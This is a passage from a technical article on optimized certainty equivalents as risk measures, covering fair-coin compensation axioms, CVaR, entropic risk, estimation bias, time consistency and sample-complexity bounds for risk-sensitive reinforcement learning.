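| 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 3/2 | 4/3 | 1 | 7/6 |

Each CVaR has a payment that removes its premium, but the payments differ. In loss terms the best offsets for the risky position are 1 for the worst half and 2 for the worst quarter, and the payments are half of these. (The text of the paper prints 1/2 for both payments, but the bounds in its appendix give 1 for the worst quarter.)

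No payment works for the average of the two measures. Whatever the value of a, an institution's risk after the toss is at least (2 + a)/3 by the worst-half measure and at least (4 − a)/3 by the worst-quarter measure. These bounds add up to 2, so the average is at least 1 for each institution, but the axiom requires 11/12. The excess is at least 1/12 per institution, so the total premium is at least 1/6.

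### Why value at risk fails

Value at risk fails in the opposite direction, because the coin toss can lower it. Suppose a position loses 100 with probability 9.75 per cent and nothing otherwise. At the 5 per cent level its value at risk is 100. If a coin decides which of two banks takes the position, each bank loses 100 with probability 4.875 per cent, so its value at risk is 0. The toss cuts the total capital held from 100 to 0, although the possible loss is the same. Blier-Wong and colleagues construct a counterexample of this kind for every level and count it as a reason to prefer CVaR. The Basel Committee's 2019 rules for trading books already used CVaR, under the name expected shortfall.

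### The place of the expected value

The mean satisfies all four axioms. Side payments do not change its value, so the premium is zero for every payment. A regulator can therefore satisfy the axioms without being cautious. Strong risk aversion rules out only a preference for variability, and variability does not affect the mean. Excluding the mean requires a further condition, such as u(t) < t for every t other than 0.

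The mean is also the one exception, met earlier, to the rule that an OCE determines its utility up to a shift. The dual form shows why. Suppose two penalty functions φ and ψ generate the same OCE, and consider a density that takes only two values, a < 1 and b > 1. Its average must be 1, which fixes the probabilities of the two values, and the penalties agree when

(φ(a) − ψ(a))/(a − 1) = (φ(b) − ψ(b))/(b − 1).

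This holds for every such pair at which the penalties are finite, so both ratios equal one constant c, and φ(z) − ψ(z) = c(z − 1). This difference averages to zero for every density and corresponds exactly to a shift of the utility.

The argument needs finite penalties on both sides of 1. The mean does not meet this condition, so utilities that are not shifts of one another can generate it.

### Equal-mean randomisation

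To single out mean-variance, Blier-Wong and colleagues add a property they call equal-mean randomisation. If X and Y have the same mean, a coin toss between them must be worth at least the average of their values, even without a side payment. Together with the three axioms, this property leaves exactly the rules E[X] − κVar(X) with κ ≥ 0.

Under mean-variance with κ = 0.005, the ticket is worth 37.5, a sure 50 is worth 50, and a fair coin toss between them is worth 43.75, exactly their average. Under exponential utility with β = 0.02, the ticket is worth 28.31 and the sure 50 is still worth 50. Their average is 39.16, but the toss is worth only 37.99. The holder of the sure 50 would have to pay the ticket holder 10.84 for both positions to be worth 39.16.

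If payoffs with equal means never need a side payment, they must share a best offset. A sure amount is its own best offset, so the best offset of every payoff is its mean. For a smooth u, this makes E[u′(X)] = 1 for every X with mean 0. Applying this condition to payoffs with one negative and one positive value shows that u′ must be linear, with u′(t) = 1 − 2κt, so u(t) = t − κt². Unless κ is 0, u′ becomes negative for large gains. The mean is therefore the only OCE with a nondecreasing utility that satisfies equal-mean randomisation. The capped quadratic utility, which corrects mean-variance's failure of monotonicity, must violate equal-mean randomisation for some pair of payoffs.

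### Axioms that select CVaR and entropic risk

Among OCEs with nondecreasing utility, only the mixtures of the mean and CVaR are positively homogeneous. To remove the mean from the mixture, Blier-Wong and colleagues add prudence, a property that Ruodu Wang and Ričardas Zitikis introduced in 2021. Prudence requires that if a sequence of payoffs converges to X with probability 1, their values do not stay above the value of X. Embrechts and colleagues interpret this as the statistical requirement that a consistent approximation of the true risk should not underestimate it.

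The mean fails this test. Let the nth payoff be 100n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, and let the winning event shrink as n grows. Every payoff has a mean of 100, but the sequence converges to 0. Any CVaR with τ below 1 is 0 once the chance of winning falls below 1 − τ. According to the paper's introduction, the mean satisfies all the axioms the paper considers. This is true of the four conditions it labels axioms, but not of prudence, which it labels a property.

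Fair-coin independence singles out the entropic risk measure. It requires that the ranking of X and Y stay the same when a fair coin toss mixes each with the same third payoff Z. CVaR violates this. At τ = 0.5, the ticket, an even chance of 0 or 100, has a CVaR of 0, as does a sure 0. Mixed with a sure 100, the ticket becomes a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 3/4 chance of 100, with a CVaR of 50. The sure 0 becomes an even chance of 0 or 100, with a CVaR of 0. Exponential utility satisfies independence because the toss averages E[exp(−βX)] and E[exp(−βZ)], which preserves the order of X and Y. Conversely, independence suggests a classical certainty equivalent, and among these only the ones with linear or exponential utility are cash additive.

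| Requirements added to the three axioms | OCEs that remain | Is the mean among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Those with a nondecreasing utility | Yes |
| Monotonicity and positive homogeneity | λE[X] + (1 − λ)CVaR_τ(X) | Yes |
| Monotonicity, positive homogeneity and prudence | CVaR_τ(X), with τ below 1 | No |
| Monotonicity and fair-coin independence | −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | Yes, as the limit β → 0 |
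| Equal-mean randomisation | E[X] − κVar(X) | Yes, with κ = 0 |

A regulator who imposes all these requirements cannot remain cautious, because only the mean satisfies them. Positive homogeneity and fair-coin independence are together enough to rule out every other measure, and so are monotonicity and equal-mean randomisation.

### How far the axioms help a regulator

Fair-coin compensation combines two requirements, and the case for one is stronger than the case for the other. The first is that a random assignment must not lower measured risk. The value-at-risk example makes this hard to reject, since banks could otherwise reduce their required capital by tossing coins while the same losses remained in the system. Many risk measures besides OCEs meet this requirement, including the average of two CVaRs.

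The other condition, that a side payment can remove the whole premium, excludes that average. Blier-Wong and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that random assignment is an established way to be fair, for example in allocating school places and breaking ties between auction bids. If institutions can trade freely on the coin, a rule that still charges them for it penalises fairness even though total losses have not increased. But a regulator who worries about both moderate and extreme losses may have good reason to average two CVaRs. It could be reasonable to accept the premium, which in the example is 1/6 on a combined requirement of 11/6, or about 9 per cent, and arises only when the positions are indivisible. The axiom is also less relevant if the institutions measure risk differently or cannot make the payment.

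A regulator who accepts the axioms must still choose u, and depending on which nondecreasing utility they pick, the ticket's OCE can be any amount from 0 to 50. The additional axioms narrow the choice to a family of utilities but do not set τ, β or κ.

Embrechts and colleagues show that entropic risk measures are the only monotone, cash-additive rules of the OCE type that are also elicitable, meaning that a forecaster can minimise an expected score by reporting the measure's true value. CVaR is not elicitable on its own, but one can score forecasts of CVaR and its quantile together. Elicitability affects how easily a regulator can compare banks' forecasts with their results.

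The parameters can also imply more caution than their names suggest. Andrieu and colleagues studied an investor who divides money between a safe asset and French shares and maximises the expected return subject to a limit on CVaR. When the limit applies to the worst 5 per cent of cases, the investor acts as if shortfalls below a reference point counted 6.6 times as much as gains. When it applies to the worst 1 per cent, the factor is 22. The median factor in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments on loss aversion was 2.25. A bank supervisor may have reasons to be stricter than the people in those experiments, but those reasons do not follow from the axioms.

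When it is unclear which utility to use, *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* takes a set of plausible utilities and uses the least favourable one. For ordinary OCEs, this gives the lowest OCE over the set. This value is still monotone, cash additive and convex, and it never exceeds the mean. But it is generally not an OCE, and when it isn't, the theorem implies that it does not satisfy fair-coin compensation.

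## Estimating it from data and applying it step by step

All the calculations so far have used known probabilities. Someone who has only a sample of payoffs, x₁, …, xₙ, can replace the expected value in the formula with the sample average:

sup over η of { η + (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ − η) }.

This plug-in estimate is the OCE of a payoff that takes each observed value with probability 1/n. If ten draws of the ticket that pays 0 or 100 include four wins, the sample has mean 40 and variance 2,400. Under the quadratic utility with κ = 0.005, the estimate is then 40 − 12 = 28, compared with a true value of 37.5.

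### Why the estimate is too high on average

A single sample can err in either direction, but over many samples the estimates average more than the true OCE. At any fixed offset, the sample total has the true total as its average. In particular, the sample total at the true best offset η* averages exactly the OCE. The estimate, however, uses whichever offset is best for the sample, and the total there is never below the total at η*. Hence

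E[ sup over η of { η + (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ − η) } ] ≥ sup over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }.

A sample of two draws of the ticket has no wins a quarter of the time, one win half the time and two wins a quarter of the time. Under the quadratic utility, the estimates are 0, 37.5 and 100, and their average weighted by these probabilities is 43.75. The table gives the average estimate for other sample sizes and utilities, with β = 0.02 for exponential utility.

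| Draws | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential | CVaR, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 43.75 | 39.16 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 38.75 | 29.91 | 12.30 |
| 100 | 50 | 37.63 | 28.46 | 3.98 |
| True value | 50 | 37.5 | 28.31 | 0 |

With one draw, the estimate equals the draw, so it averages 50 and the bias is the gap between the mean and the OCE. The bias is never larger than this, because the estimate is the OCE of the sample and so cannot exceed the sample mean. More data never increases the bias, because the sample total for n + 1 draws is the average of the totals obtained by leaving out one draw at a time, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema.

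With linear utility, the estimate is unbiased. Every offset gives the sample mean, so choosing the offset after seeing the data cannot raise the estimate. Utilities that are linear for all gains or for all losses also give the sample mean.

*Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* proves that the estimate converges to the OCE with probability 1 if u(X − η) has a finite mean square and does not change too sharply with η. If the best offset is unique, the error is approximately normal, with the standard deviation of u(X − η*) divided by √n. For the ticket under the quadratic utility, the remainders have utilities −62.5 and 37.5, with a standard deviation of 50. A typical error with 100 draws is therefore 5, which is 40 times the bias of 0.125.

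For CVaR at τ = 0.5, every offset from 0 to 100 is equally good for the ticket, but in a sample one end or the other looks better by chance. The bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n, so the last column falls slowly.

### Optimising the decision and the offset together

People usually estimate an OCE in order to choose something. If X(w) is the payoff from a decision w, the best decision solves

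sup over w and η of { η + E[u(X(w) − η)] }.

The joint search that Rockafellar and Uryasev used for CVaR works for every OCE if X(w) is concave in w.

Suppose tickets cost 40 each and a buyer can hold any quantity w, including fractions. The payoff X is −40w or 60w. One draw T of the ticket is enough to estimate the slope of the total in each variable. The estimate is 1 − u′(X − η) for the offset η and u′(X − η) · (T − 40) for the quantity w. An algorithm can adjust both variables after every draw without computing an OCE. Under the quadratic utility, the slopes average zero at w = 0.4 and η = 4. The remainders there are −20 and 20, the marginal utilities are 1.2 and 0.8, and the OCE is 2. With linear utility, the slope for w averages 10 at every quantity, so a risk-neutral buyer takes as many tickets as they can pay for.

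The derivative of the OCE with respect to w needs no term for the change in the best offset, because a small move in η from its best value does not change the total to first order. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* proves this for smooth utilities with a unique best offset. Since u′(X − η*) is the worst-case density of the dual form, the derivative is the expected derivative of the payoff under the worst-case probabilities.

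Choosing the decision from the same data adds a further upward bias, even when utility is linear. Suppose two independent tickets each pay 100 or 0 with equal chance, and someone draws once from each and picks the one that paid more. The chosen ticket shows 100 three times out of four, so its estimated mean averages 75, but its true mean is 50. One remedy is to fix the decision and then collect new draws. The plug-in estimate from the new draws is still too high on average, but the total computed from them at the old offset is too low on average, so the averages of the two bracket the true OCE.

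### One total or one step at a time

Many payoffs arrive in stages. One can apply the OCE once, to the total, or apply it afresh at each step, working backwards from the end. For two payoffs in sequence, the step-by-step value is

OCE_u(X₁ + OCE_u(X₂ given X₁)),

where the inner OCE uses the probabilities of X₂ once X₁ is known. The literature calls the one-shot version "static" and the step-by-step version "dynamic", "recursive" or "nested".

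Two independent copies of the ticket, drawn one after the other, together pay 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At τ = 0.5, the worst half consists of 0 and 100 in equal parts, so the one-shot CVaR is 50. Applying CVaR step by step gives 0, because the second ticket is worth 0 whatever the first pays, and the first is also worth 0. Under exponential utility with β = 0.02, both methods give 28.31 + 28.31 = 56.62, and under linear utility both give 100.

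The quadratic utility also gives 75 both ways, but only because the tickets are independent. They are dependent in a "second chance", where the holder draws the second ticket only if the first pays nothing.

| Utility | Two tickets, one-shot | Two tickets, step by step | Second chance, one-shot | Second chance, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Exponential, β = 0.02 | 56.62 | 56.62 | 52.28 | 52.28 |
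| Quadratic, κ = 0.005 | 75 | 75 | 65.63 | 63.87 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Linear utility gives the same answer whether the OCE is applied to the total at once or step by step, because of the law of iterated expectations, E[X₁ + X₂] = E[E[X₁ + X₂ given X₁]]. Exponential utility does too, since its OCE is the logarithm of an average. The inner step finds the sure amount c for which exp(−βc) equals the conditional average of exp(−β · total), and the outer step averages these exponentials, which gives the overall average.

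Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz say that the two methods are equivalent when there is no discounting, because the OCE is cash additive. The equivalence holds when only one stage is random, but it fails for CVaR when two stages are random, as in the example of the two tickets.

Applying the measure step by step is not always more cautious than applying it once to the final outcome. Suppose a first draw gives the holder nothing with probability 1/4, and otherwise a ticket that pays 100 with probability 2/3. The total chance of nothing is 1/2, so the one-shot CVaR at τ = 0.5 is 0. Applied step by step, CVaR at the same level is 33.33 for the ticket and 16.67 for the whole position.

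### Time consistency

A method of evaluation is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best when one solves the problem again later. One-shot CVaR is not time-consistent, as the test game of Wang and colleagues shows. The player first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a 3/4 chance of 1.5. At τ = 0.25, the best plan is to gamble only after receiving 0. The total is then 0 with probability 1/8 and 1.5 otherwise, for a CVaR of 0.75, while always gambling and never gambling both give 0.5. But if the player receives 0 and recalculates, the sure amount has a CVaR of 0.5 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, because the gamble pays nothing in its worst quarter of cases. The player therefore takes the sure amount and abandons the plan.

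Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, determined which risk measures avoid this problem. They assume that the initial risk depends only on the distribution of the final payoff, that replacing the payoff with the value the measure assigns it at a later time does not change this risk, and that a position that can lose money but never gain any has positive risk. Only the entropic risk measures and their limits, the mean and the worst outcome, satisfy all three conditions. These include measures with negative β, which describe a risk seeker, unless convexity is required. If the measure must also scale with the position, only the mean and the worst outcome remain, which excludes CVaR at every τ below 1.

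The proof starts with a small fair bet and chooses β so that the entropic measure and the unknown rule assign the bet the same risk. A long series of such bets, stopped at suitable moments, can approximate the distribution of any payoff. Because the rule is time consistent, it must value the series one bet at a time, as the entropic measure does, so the two agree on the payoff in the limit as the bets get smaller.

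*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that this result, which the original theorem stated for infinitely many periods, already holds for two. It attributes the result's restrictiveness to the assumption that only the distribution of the final payoff matters, not when people learn the outcome. If the value may also depend on the timing of information, applying any one-period measure based on distributions step by step is time-consistent, under a mild continuity condition. For example, step-by-step CVaR at τ = 0.5 values two tickets at 50 if both draws take place at once and at 0 if they take place on successive days. Someone who wants CVaR has to accept either this sensitivity to timing or, with the one-shot version, plans that they may later abandon.

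With discounting, the one-shot and step-by-step calculations give different values even for exponential utility. If the second ticket counts for half, the one-shot OCE is 47.31. The step-by-step calculation halves the second ticket's OCE instead of its prize and gives 42.47. Linear utility gives 75 both ways. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a 1976 example by Stratton Jaquette in which a person with β = 1 chooses repeatedly between gamble A, an even chance of 0 or 4, and gamble B, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Discounting cuts the stakes in each round to a quarter of those in the round before. A risk-neutral person would always take A, and a step-by-step evaluator always takes B. A one-shot evaluator takes B in the first round and A in every later round, because exponential utility is nearly linear when the stakes are small.

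### Turning the one-shot problem into an ordinary one

The best plan in the test game depends on what the player has already received, so a method that uses only the current situation cannot find it. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott handled this for CVaR in 2011 by adding a running total to the state. Wang and colleagues extended the approach to every OCE in a paper first posted in March 2024. The player starts with a budget equal to the offset η and subtracts each reward except the last from it. The player's score is zero until the end, when it becomes u(last reward − remaining budget), which equals u(total − η). Maximising the expected score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

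With η = 1.5 in the game, the budget after a first reward of 0 is 1.5, so the sure 0.5 leaves a shortfall of 1, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.375. After a first reward of 1, the budget is 0.5, which the sure amount covers exactly. The player therefore gambles only after a first reward of 0, and the total is 1.5 − 4 · ½ · 0.375 = 0.75.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for some starting budget, the best policy for the enlarged problem attains the highest OCE of any policy, including those that use the full history. Their learning guarantee assumes a fixed number of steps, a total reward between 0 and 1, and an ordinary learning algorithm that is optimistic, meaning its value estimates are (almost) never below the best achievable value. The cumulative shortfall from the best OCE is then at most the ordinary algorithm's regret bound times the largest absolute value of u between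 −1 and 1, plus any slack in the optimism. The multiplier is 1 for the mean and 1/τ for CVaR. A second version, which improves a policy gradually, requires the total reward to take finitely many values, and its bound grows with the number of values. In the game, the two versions reached average CVaRs of 0.75 and 0.71. With neural networks, the second version stayed for a while at a policy without memory before it reached the best one.

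Under linear utility the budget is unnecessary, since u(total − η) is the total minus a constant.

### Learning from a simulator

Mortensen and Talebi studied the step-by-step version in May 2026. Their agent moves among S states and chooses among A actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, as before. The value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · OCE_u(V(s′)) },

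where R(s, a) is the reward and s′ the random next state. The agent does not know the transition probabilities but can ask a simulator for a next state from any state and action.

The algorithm queries the simulator equally often for every pair of state and action and uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. Starting from a guess, it then applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Because the OCE is monotone and cash additive, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The estimates therefore converge to the exact solution for the estimated model, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

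Let H = 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total reward. To estimate all values to within ε with a chosen probability, it is enough to draw about

S · A · u(−H)² / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)². (The printed theorem omits the failure probability from the logarithm, although the proof needs it.) The proof bounds the error by the difference between the true and the estimated average of u(V(s′) − η), for the worst η between 0 and H. A standard inequality handles each fixed η. But the worst η depends on the data, so the proof covers the interval with a fine grid and applies the inequality at every grid point.

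The utility enters mainly through u(−H), the largest penalty a remainder can incur. For γ = 0.99, H is 100.

| Utility | Size of u(−100) | Samples relative to linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 1 |
| Quadratic, κ = 0.005 | 150 | 2.25 |
| Exponential, β = 0.02 | 319 | 10.2 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 220,255 | about 4.9 million |

These upper bounds are not tight. For linear utility, the bound on value learning grows as H⁴, whereas the best risk-neutral methods need only H³. Those methods rely on expected rewards adding up over time, a property most OCEs lack.

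For CVaR, the general theorem gives S·A·H⁶/(ε²τ²) samples for finding a policy. Deng, Khan and Zou had already proved in 2025 that S·A·H⁴/(ε²τ²) samples are enough, and that for small τ no algorithm can succeed on all problems with fewer than about S·A·H⁴/(ε²τ). Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/τ, which is 20 at τ = 0.05. Mortensen and Talebi add a lower bound of S·A·H²/(ε²τ²). If correct, it would exceed the earlier lower bound only when τ is below about 1/H², or 0.0001 for γ = 0.99.

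Its dependence on τ is doubtful. The hard problems behind it have one random transition, which succeeds with probability p, and the general recipe gives a bound proportional to p(1 − p)Δ²/ε², where Δ is the rate at which the value rises with p. For CVaR, Δ is H/τ only if the failure probability 1 − p is below τ. If 1 − p is above τ, CVaR is 0 regardless of p. So p(1 − p) is below τ, and the recipe gives at most H²/(ε²τ), which is weaker than the 2025 bound at every τ.

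### Utilities that no algorithm can learn

The bound becomes infinite if u(−H) is −∞, and a better proof would not fix this. Mortensen and Talebi show that if u takes the value −∞ somewhere and u(t) < t for some gain t, no fixed number of samples lets any algorithm guarantee an error below a certain threshold.

Their example has three states. The good state pays 1 at every step forever, and the bad state pays nothing forever. The starting state pays nothing and leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise. If p = 1, the start is worth γH. If p is below 1, even slightly, the agent may end up with 0 and has to choose an offset that allows for it. Let m be the largest debt at which u is finite. Any offset above m makes the OCE −∞, because the bad state would leave a larger debt. The best total with an offset of at most m is no more than m + u(H − m), which is below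 H when H is large enough. The value of the start therefore drops by at least

γ · { (H − m) − u(H − m) }

as soon as p falls below 1. (The printed proof has γ(H − m), which is too large in general, but the corrected drop is still positive.)

For example, let γ = 0.99 and let u be 0 for gains and −∞ for losses, so that the OCE is the worst outcome. The start is worth 99 if p = 1 and 0 if p = 0.999999. When p = 0.999999, a thousand samples include a failure in only about one run in a thousand. In the other runs, the data are the same as when p = 1, so a learner must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong by at least 49.5 in one of them. To be right 95 per cent of the time in both cases, it needs more than 2.3 million samples. This requirement grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every p. The same argument applies to the choice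 between two actions, one certain to succeed and one almost certain. It also applies to the one-shot OCE, since only one transition is random.

With a finite utility, the value changes continuously with p, so a small error in estimating p causes only a small error in the value. The only learnable utilities that take the value −∞ are those with u(t) = t for every gain, whose OCE is the mean. In the example, such a utility gives the start a value of 99p, even if u is −∞ for every loss. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for all problems at once. Someone who knows that each possible transition has a probability of at least 1 per cent can learn the worst outcome quickly, because a few hundred draws will almost certainly include every possible transition.

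### Learning from recorded data

Sometimes there is no simulator, only a record of past behaviour. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, from October 2026, gives algorithms for this case that handle both the step-by-step and the one-shot OCE. The data are K recorded runs of T steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. The analysis makes two main assumptions. Between −T and T, the slope of u must not exceed some number L, which rules out utilities that drop to −∞ in that range. The data must also cover what the best policy does, meaning that no combination of state and action is more than C times as frequent under that policy as in the data.

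Both algorithms estimate the probabilities from the record and then subtract a safety margin from each estimated value. The margin is larger for actions that appear rarely in the record. It counters the upward bias described above. Without it, an agent that picks the highest estimate would tend to pick actions whose estimated values are too high.

With high probability, the one-shot policy falls short of the best OCE by at most about T²L · √(CS/K), plus a small error from rounding the budget to a grid. The step-by-step bound has the same form, with the range of u over the remaining steps in place of TL. Linear utility has L = 1 and gives the usual risk-neutral algorithm. CVaR has L = 1/τ, so at τ = 0.05 it needs 400 times as many runs as linear utility for the same guarantee. Exponential utility has L = exp(βT).

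The paper also proves a lower bound that shrinks with √K at the same rate. The bound's utility factor comes from a problem in which a large reward arrives with probability 1/(2T). This factor is the difference between the utilities of the two remainders at the best offset. For CVaR with τ below 1 − 1/(2T), the best offset is 0 and both remainders have utility 0, so the lower bound is 0. It therefore does not limit how well an algorithm could do for CVaR at the usual levels.
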